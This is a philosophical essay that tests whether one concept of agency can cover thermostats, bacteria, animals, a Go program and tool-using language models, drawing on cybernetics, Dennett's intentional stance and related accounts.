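# Can one concept of "agent" cover thermostats, organisms and AI systems?

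## The question and the test cases

An agent is a system that acts, rather than merely having things happen in it or to it, and agency is the capacity that makes a system an agent. The clearest agents are human beings, but biologists also apply the word to bacteria, economists to companies, software firms to programs that book flights, and some writers on artificial intelligence to thermostats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest known use of the word in English is in an alchemical treatise of 1471, where an agent is a force that can act on matter. That sense is broad enough to include acid. Philosophers have usually meant something much narrower, a being that does things intentionally. Most of the systems people argue about today fall somewhere between acid and human beings.

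A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches a heater to keep the room within a set range. A bacterium senses the chemicals around it and changes its swimming to stay near food. In both cases the response alters what the system senses next, yet many people call only the bacterium an agent. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025), published in the journal *Organisms*, states without qualification that organisms are agents and that agency is a major distinction between the living and the inert. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies one checklist to seven systems and places the thermostat below the minimum for being an agent, because it compares the current temperature with a target but nothing in it appraises what matters.

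A contributor to Edge, an online forum for scientists, asked how bacteria swimming toward sugar can be doing something when they are physical systems and physics describes only things that happen. The same problem arises for the thermostat. So either some difference between the two bears on agency, or the usual view that the bacterium acts and the thermostat doesn't is a prejudice in favour of living things. To tell which, we have to know how each of them works.

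### How a thermostat works

The simplest room thermostat senses temperature with a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends when the temperature changes. As the room cools, an electrical contact on the strip's free end moves until it touches a fixed one, which closes a circuit and starts the heater. As the room warms, the strip bends back, the contacts separate and the heater stops. A user chooses the set point, the target temperature (say 20 degrees), by moving a lever that turns the strip's mount. This changes how cold the room must get before the contacts meet. The device has no computer, and its set point is just the position of a piece of metal.

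If the heater went on and off at exactly 20 degrees, it would switch constantly. A small magnet near the contacts prevents this by holding them together until the strip pulls hard enough to break away. The heater might then come on below 19 degrees and go off above 21. Between these temperatures it stays as it was, so at 20 degrees it is on if the room has been warming and off if the room has been cooling. Even this device responds to more than the present temperature, because the position of its contacts stores one bit of information about the past.

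Some thermostats also contain an "anticipator", a wire that warms the strip slightly while the heater runs, so that the contacts open early and the heat left in the system does not warm the room past the target temperature. Nobody thinks the wire foresees anything, but its name shows how easily people apply the vocabulary of agency to parts that can be described completely without it.

Engineers call the whole arrangement a control system, meaning a device that measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference.

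### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating six to eight stiff filaments called flagella. When the flagella turn counterclockwise, they gather into a bundle and push the cell along a fairly straight path, called a "run". When they turn clockwise, they fly apart and the cell tumbles roughly on the spot before setting off in a new direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports that a run lasts about one second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second, and that in a thin liquid the new direction is on average 68 degrees away from the old one. In uniform surroundings, the cell therefore follows a random walk.

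The cell moves toward food by varying how long it keeps going in one direction, because it cannot aim. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* describes a simple version of the rule, in which a signalling system compares the present concentration of an attractant with the past concentration, and the cell runs if the concentration is rising and tumbles otherwise. More precisely, a change in concentration shifts the odds of a tumble, and single runs still vary a great deal. Runs that happen to lead toward food therefore tend to last longer, and over many runs the cell drifts up the gradient, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis.

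They also know the chemistry in detail. *Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides* describes how an attractant changes the shape of receptors in the cell's membrane, which makes an enzyme named CheA less active. CheA starts a chain of reactions that attaches phosphate to a second protein, CheY, and this form of CheY makes the motors produce tumbles. More attractant therefore means less CheY with phosphate attached, and so fewer tumbles.

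The comparison with the past depends on a slower process. Two other enzymes add or remove small chemical tags, called methyl groups, on the receptors until the receptors' activity returns to a middle level, even though the attractant is still there. The tags lag behind changes in the surroundings. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* describes this lag as a short-term memory, because the tags reflect the concentration a moment ago while the binding of the attractant reflects the concentration now.

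*Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* classes the return to the middle level as integral negative feedback, a control method in which a system sums its output over a period and uses the sum to correct the input. Bacteria also have something like a thermostat's set point, although they move to a favoured temperature, whereas a thermostat changes the temperature of the room. *Behaviors and Strategies of Bacterial Navigation in Chemical and Nonchemical Gradients* explains how a single type of receptor can make this possible, by changing from a sensor of warmth to a sensor of cold once its methyl tags pass a critical level. The thermostat and the bacterium both have feedback and a trace of memory, so neither feature can be what distinguishes the bacterium.

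The bacterium differs from the thermostat in other ways too. It builds and repairs itself, nobody designed it, and it dies if it fails to find food. It is also active when nothing prompts it. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, emphasise this last difference, arguing that organisms start their activity from within and so are not "mere stimulus-response machines". *E. coli* goes on running and tumbling in a uniform liquid, while a thermostat in a room of steady temperature does nothing. But activity from within cannot be enough by itself to make something an agent, because a wound-up clock also keeps going without a prompt. Potter and Mitchell treat it as only one of eight criteria that are supposed to work together.

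### The standard conception of action

Philosophers have a standard account of action, so it is natural to apply it to both systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces it to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who wrote their main works on the subject from the 1950s onward. On this account, anything a person does unintentionally counts as action only because of its connection with something the person does intentionally, and to do something intentionally is, at least typically, to do it for a reason.

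Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, analyses a reason as a pair of mental states: a favourable attitude toward actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson adds that a person acts because of a reason only if the pair causes the action, since someone can have a good reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason.

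Suppose that by flipping the switch the man also alerts a prowler he didn't know was there. Davidson treats this as one action with several descriptions. It is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under "alerting the prowler". His criterion of agency is therefore that a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under some description. Someone who tips out a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, is the agent of the spill because they meant to tip out the cup. If the coffee spills because a neighbour jogs their hand, the spill is not their action.

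The account has a well-known gap, which is that a person's desire and belief can cause a movement that is not something the person did. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. To exclude such cases, the account must require that the mental states cause the action "in the right way", and philosophers have argued for half a century about what that means.

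For people, the standard conception works well in spite of this, and Davidson built it for them. He opens his 1971 essay on agency by asking which events in a person's life are deeds and which are mere happenings. Among the attitudes that can figure in a reason, he lists moral views, aesthetic principles and economic prejudices. None of these fits *E. coli*. The account of phosphate and methyl groups explains the cell's long run without assuming that it wants sugar and believes there is more ahead, though one can describe it that way. It is hard to see what the cell would do differently if it had no beliefs. The same goes for the thermostat, so the standard conception does treat the two alike, by excluding both. It may exclude much more, including dogs, because Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the right kind of attitudes.

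Some accept the result for simple organisms. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher and theoretical biologist James DiFrisco argues that "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about one another's intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and that nobody has made clear how to apply it to things that have none of these. Psychologists can be just as strict. *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* reserves the word for things with mental states and treats being animate as a separate matter. Kevin Mitchell, the neuroscientist of the eight criteria, takes the opposite view in the *Quanta* essay, that all living organisms act in the world as causes in their own right.

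The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position between them, on which the standard theory covers one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds that need no beliefs or desires. This is probably the easiest position to hold, but whoever takes it must still say what the simpler kinds share with the central one that makes them all agency.

### Seven test cases

A proposed answer to that question needs testing on a varied set of systems, and seven are enough to show where the main accounts disagree. The first, a falling rock, is clearly not an agent. *Agents and Devices* (2018) points out that a wish to reach the ground would not explain why a falling stone follows a parabola rather than some other path, whereas Newtonian physics gives the path directly. The thermostat and the bacterium come next, followed by the plant, whose shoots turn toward light although it has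 no nervous system and responds mostly by growing. If it seems less of an agent than the bacterium, that may be only because it is slow.

For most people, an animal that learns is the clearest case of an agent after human beings. *Quanta* uses the example of a hare chased by a fox. Genes may make the hare generally cautious, but whether it darts left or right depends on the immediate circumstances and on what it has learned.

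The remaining two cases are artificial. One is a trained game-playing program such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game go. It acts according to a policy, a rule that determines its actions, or their probabilities, from its inputs and history. Training shapes the policy, but once training stops the policy is frozen, meaning that it no longer changes with experience. *Agents and Devices* observes that a mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. This is a reason to treat AlphaGo as an agent. *Discovering Agents* (2022) instead defines agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. It concludes that a frozen policy generally would not adapt, and so is not an agent.

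The last case is a language model using tools. The model produces text. Software around it, often called a harness, turns some of that text into commands, such as a web search or a change to a file, and feeds the results back to the model. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* lists prompts, tasks and scheduled triggers as what starts such a system. Unlike the Go program, the system has no single built-in objective such as winning, and it typically gets its goal from the prompt.

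The seven cases also differ in how predictable they are. A system is deterministic if its complete present state and its inputs allow only one next state, and nondeterministic if they allow more than one. The simple thermostat appears deterministic. The bacterium appears nondeterministic, since *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion* describes the reversal of its motors as a matter of chance. This doesn't settle the question, though, because a deterministic system with too many molecules to track would give the same statistics. It is also disputed whether an agent has to be nondeterministic.

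### What consistency requires

Applying a concept consistently means using the same criteria for every case, classifying the clear cases correctly, and reaching the same verdict no matter who describes the case. People can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other two.

It is easy to shift the criteria without noticing. Someone might count the bacterium as an agent because its swimming tends to bring it to food, but exclude the thermostat because it is only a mechanism. This tests the bacterium for a goal and the thermostat for the lack of a mechanical explanation. Both pass the first test, since the thermostat's switching tends to bring the room to 20 degrees, and both fail the second, since the bacterium's mechanism is known in molecular detail. DiFrisco suspects that much of the work on biological agency relies on this sort of ambiguity. The philosopher of biology Samir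 Okasha, also in *Quanta*, complains more mildly that "agency" is often a grand name for an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists never doubted.

Treating cases differently is not always a mistake. Someone who holds that agents must maintain themselves, and excludes the thermostat for that reason, has applied one criterion throughout. A single concept can also allow degrees of agency. Potter and Mitchell treat their criteria as dimensions along which organisms vary, so a hare can be more of an agent than a bacterium by the same measure.

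A definition can also be uniform and still get clear cases wrong. The alchemist's sense of the word includes the rock, because it acts on whatever it lands on. *Discovering Agents* takes human beings as the prototype and checks that its definition includes them, because people usually change what they do when they learn that the consequences have changed. A definition that requires language includes adults but excludes infants, and its defenders need to justify that exclusion. There is no agreed verdict on whether a thermostat is an agent, so a definition cannot get that case wrong in the same way. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) says that thermostats and cells are "agent-like" only in a broad and metaphorical sense. This groups cells with thermostats, which conflicts with the paper in *Organisms*.

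Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on who describes it. *Agents and Devices* describes the thermostat both as a device that starts heating when the temperature is too low and as an agent that acts to keep the temperature close to the command. The two descriptions are about equally simple, so two people can agree on every fact about the strip and the switch and still disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent.

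A stricter definition may not help. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) starts from a definition that requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its outputs to pursue that goal. It argues that someone must still choose where the boundary lies and what the goal is. For example, under the definition in *Discovering Agents*, an existing thermostat is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known of a change in the heater.

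Agency may always be relative to such choices, as motion is relative to a point of reference. If so, a verdict is consistent if the choices behind it are stated. It would be inconsistent to leave them unstated and change them between the thermostat and the bacterium.

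## The view that any goal-seeking control system is an agent

On the inclusive view, any system is an agent if it senses its surroundings and acts on them in a way that tends to bring about a goal. This is a test of behaviour, so it does not matter what the system is made of, where it came from or whether it has a mind. Thermostats and bacteria therefore both count as agents.

### Purpose as feedback

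The view comes mainly from a seven-page wartime essay that helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of an attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) look only at how a thing's output relates to its input and ignore what is inside it. They count any change of a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the thing itself is the source of the energy, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as when someone throws an object. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing has a definite relation in space or time to another object or event.

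Many machines fail this test. A clock's owner has a purpose for it, but the clock's own movement leads to no particular final condition. People can fire a gun at random, so hitting a target is not part of how it works. A target-seeking torpedo passes, because signals from the target correct its course whenever it strays. This is negative feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues think that all purposeful behaviour needs it in some form, because a thing must get signals from a goal at some time in order to reach it. The signals need not arrive during the movement. A frog, for example, strikes at a fly too quickly for anything it sees after the start to alter the strike.

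The essay's definitions exclude a falling rock, because its behaviour is passive, but include a bacterium that swims under its own power and changes course according to the concentration of food. The essay does not mention thermostats, but its definitions imply that a thermostat behaves purposefully only when considered together with the heater and its fuel. This is because the thermostat controls energy that the heater supplies, and the essay classes the control of outside energy as passive, giving a soaring bird as the example.

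The essay's best argument for analysing machines and organisms in the same way comes from medicine. A patient with a disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, shows nothing obviously wrong at rest, but when the patient tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A light-seeking machine that corrects itself too strongly misses a moving lamp in the same way, because each overshoot produces a larger correction in the opposite direction. Rosenblueth and his co-authors therefore suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback. If the same fault can upset the pursuit of a goal in a person and in a machine, the machine's "goal" is more than a figure of speech. This doesn't yet make the machine an agent, a word the essay never uses. Those who hold the inclusive view add that pursuing a goal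 in this sense counts as acting.

### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the essay's definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that even a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it move. This is true, but it is a weak objection because the essay he was criticizing concedes that the bare notion of behaviour is too broad to be useful, and goes on to narrow it.

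His harder case is a torpedo that a ship pulls in by a rope fixed to the torpedo's nose. The torpedo reaches the ship, and the rope corrects its course when something pushes it aside. The 1943 definitions exclude this torpedo because the ship supplies the energy. But if the torpedo has its own engine and the rope only steers, its behaviour is active and the rope still opposes every deviation. It is hard to see why being steered by the sound of a ship's propeller should make a torpedo purposeful if being steered by a rope does not. A defender of the inclusive view should probably accept both torpedoes as purposeful.

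Taylor also doubted that anyone can pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A thermostat's switching keeps the room near 20 degrees, but it also uses up fuel and wears out the contacts. Feedback partly explains why only the first of these is its goal. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer and restores the temperature, but nothing in the thermostat speeds up the wear when the contacts wear too slowly. The goal is whatever the system holds steady against disturbances, and we can find this out without asking the owner. It may not be what the owner has in mind, though. A lamp placed under the thermostat will keep the heater off while the room goes cold, because the thermostat, strictly speaking, controls the temperature of its own metal strip.

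In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor emphatically objected to almost everything in their essay. *The Things We Do* quotes an example from this reply, in which a car chases a man and may be steered by a driver or a mechanism. The example works well against the view that the car's behaviour must differ in the two cases, but it has no force against the view that the behaviour is the same and purpose is something more than behaviour.

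### Definitions from artificial intelligence

Several definitions from AI research are about as broad. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A function from everything the agent has perceived so far to an action completely describes its behaviour. The thermostat has such a function, and because its magnet delays the switching, its action depends on past temperatures as well as the current one. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots.

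By the same definition, a pocket calculator is an agent that "perceives" the keys 2 + 2 = and "acts" by displaying 4. Russell and Norvig admit this, but say that this description hardly helps anyone understand a calculator. They intend the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else. They also have a stricter standard, autonomy, which an agent lacks to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives. A simple thermostat learns nothing and so has hardly any autonomy, but it is still an agent by their definition.

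David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook goes further in its section *Agents Situated in Environments*, which calls the thermostat an agent and attributes preferences to it, such as keeping the room at a pleasant temperature, though it arguably does not know it has them. Poole and Mackworth do not even require an agent to have a purpose. They group agents without preferences together as "nature", and they treat the choice between the two kinds as a modelling assumption. It may be right to model a dog as having goals for one application and as part of nature for another.

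In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected that if any input counts as sensing and any output as acting, every program is an agent. Their own, narrower definition requires a system to be part of an environment, and to sense it and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. An ordinary payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then waits for someone to start it again. A thermostat, with its one or two senses and single action, does qualify, as does a bacterium, though they remark that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes.

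The main requirement in this definition is that an agent's actions affect what it later senses. This excludes a language model that answers one question and stops, for much the same reasons as it excludes the payroll program. The model qualifies if a harness keeps feeding the results of its commands back to it. A Go program also qualifies during a game, even if its policy is frozen. The phrase "its own agenda" adds little, since Franklin and Graesser allow the agenda to consist of goals that a designer put there. They also make agency relative to an environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark, and by the same reasoning a thermostat stops being one when its heater breaks.

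Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set three conditions for agency. An agent must be interactive (it changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change its state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). They apply all three at a chosen "level of abstraction", which a companion paper, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), defines as a finite set of observables, meaning the features someone has decided to record and the values each can take. This choice can greatly affect what a system seems to do. Chess, for example, looks almost random to a spectator who can tell only which column each piece is in.

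Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on the level at which we describe it, meaning which variables we record. Suppose we record the room's temperature, the position of the lever and the state of the heater. The thermostat is interactive, and perhaps adaptable, because moving the lever changes its switching rule. But it changes state only when the temperature or the lever does, so it is not autonomous and not an agent. Now suppose we stop recording the lever. The room is at a steady 18 degrees with the heater off. When an unseen user turns the lever up, the heater comes on although the recorded temperature has not changed, and from then on it switches at different temperatures. At this level the same thermostat meets all three conditions for being an agent. One could reply that leaving out the lever is a mistake, but then the verdict depends on a rule for choosing levels, which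 the three conditions do not provide.

The conditions may also be too easy for parts of a system to meet. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that the tentacles of an octopus satisfy them. Franklin and Graesser would not see this as a problem. They describe a robot named Herbert whose control system has several layers, each sensing and acting for its own task, and they count every layer as an agent.

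### Persistence and plasticity

These definitions rely on goals or agendas without saying exactly how to recognise one. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea use a test from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who found persistence and plasticity in all goal-directed behaviour. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that course from many different starting points. A dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung shows both. It walks directly away from the pile, where rivals might steal the ball. It keeps its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand, and it gets away from the pile wherever it starts.

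The thermostat has both features. It brings the room back to temperature after someone opens a window, and it gets there from 12 degrees as well as from 18. But a thermostat that controls a heater can do nothing about a heatwave, and animals have similar limits. Russell and Norvig also discuss a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Beetles persist when something blocks their path, but this one doesn't adjust to losing the ball. So a claim that a system is goal-directed is incomplete without an account of which disturbances the system can cope with.

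The test is also wider than the one in the 1943 essay. A rock falling down a well passes it, because the rock reaches the bottom even if it bounces off the wall, and would do so from any point above the opening. A marble in a bowl meets the test more fully, since it rolls back after every push. Babcock and McShea accept this result and call the rock "minimally goal directed", but they deny that being goal-directed is enough to make something an agent.

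### Agency as internal control

They argue that in every goal-directed system, a small thing moves within a larger external field that directs it. For the dung beetle, this field is the polarised light of the sky. The beetle's eyes and nerves are necessary, but they contain no information about which way leads away from the pile, and a memorised series of steps would be useless once something knocked the beetle off course. In experiments that support this view, beetles fitted with small shields that blocked their view of the sky could not find their way from the pile.

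Babcock and McShea argue that the beetle has agency even though light from the sky directs it, because there are also fields inside the beetle. The light directs a region of its brain, which directs smaller regions, and these direct its muscles. They identify agency with this internal direction. They compare two swimmers moving away from the shore. A current is carrying the first, who cannot resist it. The second is swimming away from noisy children. The noise comes from outside, but the swimmer's own wish for quiet controls the muscles. Both movements are goal-directed, but only the second swimmer is leaving the shore as an agent.

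They take a modest definition of control from Daniel Dennett and the psychologist B. F. Skinner. One thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up in the second. Control in this sense requires neither intention nor freedom from determinism. A system is then an agent to the extent that what controls its behaviour is inside it.

The rock has almost no agency because it controls no part of itself. A hurricane has some once an eye and an eye wall form, because the much larger rotation of the storm directs them. The warm air rising from the ocean also directs the storm, but from outside, which gives it no more agency than the rock. A bacterium has some agency too, because it has a wall, a genome and flagella that it controls. Babcock and McShea think it has more when there is no food gradient around it, because a gradient takes over part of the control. Without one, the cell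 goes wherever its own parts drive it until it starves. They consider this a virtue of the theory because they think organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency and survive by giving up some of it to their surroundings.

Babcock and McShea do not discuss thermostats, but their theory implies that a thermostat has a little agency. The air and the user who moves the lever both direct the metal strip from outside. Inside, the strip moves a contact, which a magnet holds in place, and this is one shallow layer of internal control. If we draw the boundary around the whole heated house, the air becomes an internal field and much more of the control is inside. Babcock and McShea see the same difficulty with ants, where the agent may be the colony, and they accept that agency is uncertain whenever the boundary is uncertain.

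### Are the strange verdicts mistakes?

Someone can hold that any goal-seeking control system is an agent without counting hurricanes as agents. Babcock and McShea do count them, which seems reasonable for consistency, since they apply the same test to the hurricane as to the bacterium. They also point out that a rival definition, by Sultan and colleagues, has trouble excluding hurricanes. Those biologists say that an agent can "transduce, configure, and respond to" the conditions it meets, and a hurricane takes energy from warm air, uses it to keep itself going and forms an eye in response to conditions within it. Excluding the hurricane requires a further criterion. The engineers' idea of a control system supplies one, because nothing in a hurricane compares a measured quantity with a target. A thermostat does make that comparison, so it still counts as an agent.

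The verdict on the bacterium is less defensible, because it does not follow from the theory. To explain control, Babcock and McShea describe a person throwing dice. The hand's movements determine how the dice land, but the thrower does not control the result and so is not an agent with respect to it. A bacterium in a uniform liquid is in a similar position. Its tumbles determine which way it goes next, but nothing in the cell steers it one way rather than another. When the gradient disappears, the surroundings stop controlling where the cell goes, but the cell does not gain that control. The cell does control its flagella, but it also controls them inside a gradient.

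The theory also measures agency in two ways, by the share of control that lies inside the system and by the number and depth of the levels inside it. When the bacterium loses the gradient, its share rises but its levels stay the same. The first measure alone would give a wound-up clock in a sealed box nearly complete agency. The second measure is what places a beetle above a bacterium and a human being above a beetle. Babcock and McShea could therefore drop the claim about the gradient and keep most of what they want.

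### Flashlights and marbles

Definitions of agency that require feedback exclude some of the trivial things that inclusive definitions are often criticized for admitting. A flashlight stores energy, acts on its surroundings and has a switch that controls when it does so. A garden lamp that comes on at dusk also has a sensor. The definition in *Intelligent Agents* covers the lamp, but Franklin and Graesser's does not if the lamp's light doesn't reach its own sensor, because then its action has no effect on what it senses later.

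The marble in a bowl is a harder case. It has persistence and plasticity. It also fits Taylor's restatement of negative feedback, in which the effects of a thing's behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. As the marble climbs, the bowl turns it back. The 1943 essay excludes the marble only by requiring active behaviour. This requirement matches the ordinary idea that an agent does something and is not merely pushed, but it makes agency depend heavily on where the energy comes from. It would also exclude a glider that steers itself to a landing strip.

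The other reply is that agency comes in degrees and a marble has almost none. This is reasonable, since a concept like mass can apply to every everyday object and still be useful. But mass is useful because we can measure it. Babcock and McShea offer only a rough ordering, in which more internal levels and more independent systems usually mean more agency, and they call this connection heuristic. They give no rule for counting levels, so it is unclear whether the magnet in a thermostat adds one. Two people can agree that the thermostat has a little agency, but without such a rule they cannot find out whether it has more than a hurricane.

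## The view that an agent is whatever is best explained by goals and beliefs

Several philosophers and computer scientists hold that a system is an agent if the best way to explain and predict its behaviour is to treat it as having goals and beliefs, and as doing what it believes will achieve those goals. For example, it may help to think of a thermostat as wanting a warm room, but it probably doesn't help to think of a hurricane as wanting anything. The standard conception of action also requires beliefs and desires, but it requires them to cause the action. On this view it is enough, at least to begin with, that ascribing them works. A thermostat could therefore count as an agent again, though people who take this approach disagree about whether it does.

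### Three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that even a thermostat has beliefs. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thought such ascriptions were easiest to make for machines we understand completely, such as thermostats, but most useful for those we hardly understand.

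He ascribes three beliefs to a simple thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and one goal, that the room should be all right. It believes the room is all right when the temperature is in the range where it leaves the heater as it was. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. He also sees no need to credit it with understanding the concept "too cold", since the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language.

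McCarthy limits which beliefs people may ascribe. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, arise from observation or from earlier beliefs, and combine with the goals to account for as much of the behaviour as possible. People should also ascribe no more beliefs than they need to explain the behaviour, so they should ascribe none to a stone that neither changes nor behaves.

He concedes that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. But he points out that the three beliefs stay the same across many thermostats that measure temperature in different ways. The vocabulary can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, and the fault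 was a stuck valve. If someone cut the wires between a thermostat and its furnace, he would still say that the thermostat knows the room is too cold, since this might help whoever has to fix it.

The case for ascribing goals and beliefs is stronger for complicated programs. Even someone with a complete listing of a program usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings may be a billion times too slow. If a shared computer refuses to run someone's program, it may be quickest to ask whether the system believes that this user's quota has run out.

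### Is it only a metaphor?

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought it absurd to attribute literal beliefs to a thermostat. He asked readers to consider what it would mean for "the hunk of metal on the wall" to have beliefs in exactly the sense that we, our spouses and our children have them. He took it as a metaphor when people say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. Because our tools are extensions of our purposes, he argued, we naturally describe them in terms that literally apply only to us.

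Searle also insists that the difference between mental and non-mental systems must lie in the systems themselves. If it depended on the observer, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. In the same paper's "Chinese room" argument, a person who knows no Chinese follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols and gives answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Searle concludes that the right inputs, outputs and program are not enough for understanding. If he is right, successful prediction cannot by itself show that a system really has beliefs.

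McCarthy can answer the point about hurricanes, because his rules limit what an observer may ascribe, but the charge about "exactly the same sense" is harder to answer. If we say that a woman believes the room is too cold, we usually imply that she knows what cold is and might put on a coat. Nothing like this is true of the thermostat, so we convey less when we ascribe the same belief to it. The ascription may therefore fail McCarthy's own condition for legitimacy, even where it is useful.

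### Three ways to predict a system

Daniel Dennett tried to give an account of belief that would allow both the thermostat and the woman to have beliefs, even though they differ greatly. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he introduced the idea of a system that one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In *True Believers* (1981), he compared this method of prediction with two others.

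In the physical stance, we predict a system from what it is made of, what affects it and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery, though the method fails if the clock breaks or gets too cold to run.

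In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do what furthers its goals, given its beliefs. This often leaves several possibilities open, but it can still rule out many others. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering, and a good player will probably make one of these.

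Dennett thinks the strategy works on people, most other mammals, fish and even clams. It also works on a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler once it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. It works on plants too: where spring storms come late, he advises growing apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has arrived. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

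This view could count everything as an agent. We could explain why a lectern stays put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so attributing them doesn't help us predict anything new. The same reply excludes a falling rock.

But an engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need the intentional stance either, and sufficiently clever Martians might not need it for us. Suppose they could predict the stock market from the motions of particles. Dennett argues that they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, all with much the same effect on the market. What these have in common is visible only to someone who sees them as ways of ordering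 shares. We are therefore free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. (Whether this makes agency itself an objective matter is a further dispute.)

### A thermostat with eyes and ears

Dennett calls the thermostat almost too degenerate a case to hold our attention. He grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the boiler is on, but then removes most of their content because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most, it believes that some quantity is too high or too low and that a certain response will correct this. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had different attachments.

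Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. It also learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is told that it is in Winnipeg in December. It buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, its internal states play a larger role, because they now combine to produce conclusions, and the device becomes harder to use for anything except heating a room. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical. Dennett is then willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in, though he says there is no "magic moment" at which these beliefs begin.

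The frozen Go program is an awkward case for Dennett's account. It is easy to predict by supposing that it wants to win, but its only connection to the world is an encoded board position. If the same encoding stood for something other than stones, nothing inside the program would be different. A language model that searches the web, changes files and reads the results has many more connections. In animals, predictability of this kind and rich connections to the world usually go together, but software can have one without the other. Someone who uses Dennett's account to rank artificial systems has to decide how much weight to give each.

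### The unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, shares much of Dennett's approach but would add a condition that excludes the thermostat. He asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs when chemistry offers deeper and more precise explanations. His answer is that beliefs and desires sometimes bring together behaviours that otherwise have nothing in common, which he considers a better reason than our ignorance of the chemistry. Bennett would attribute beliefs and desires only to systems whose behaviour they unify in this way, a requirement he calls the unity condition.

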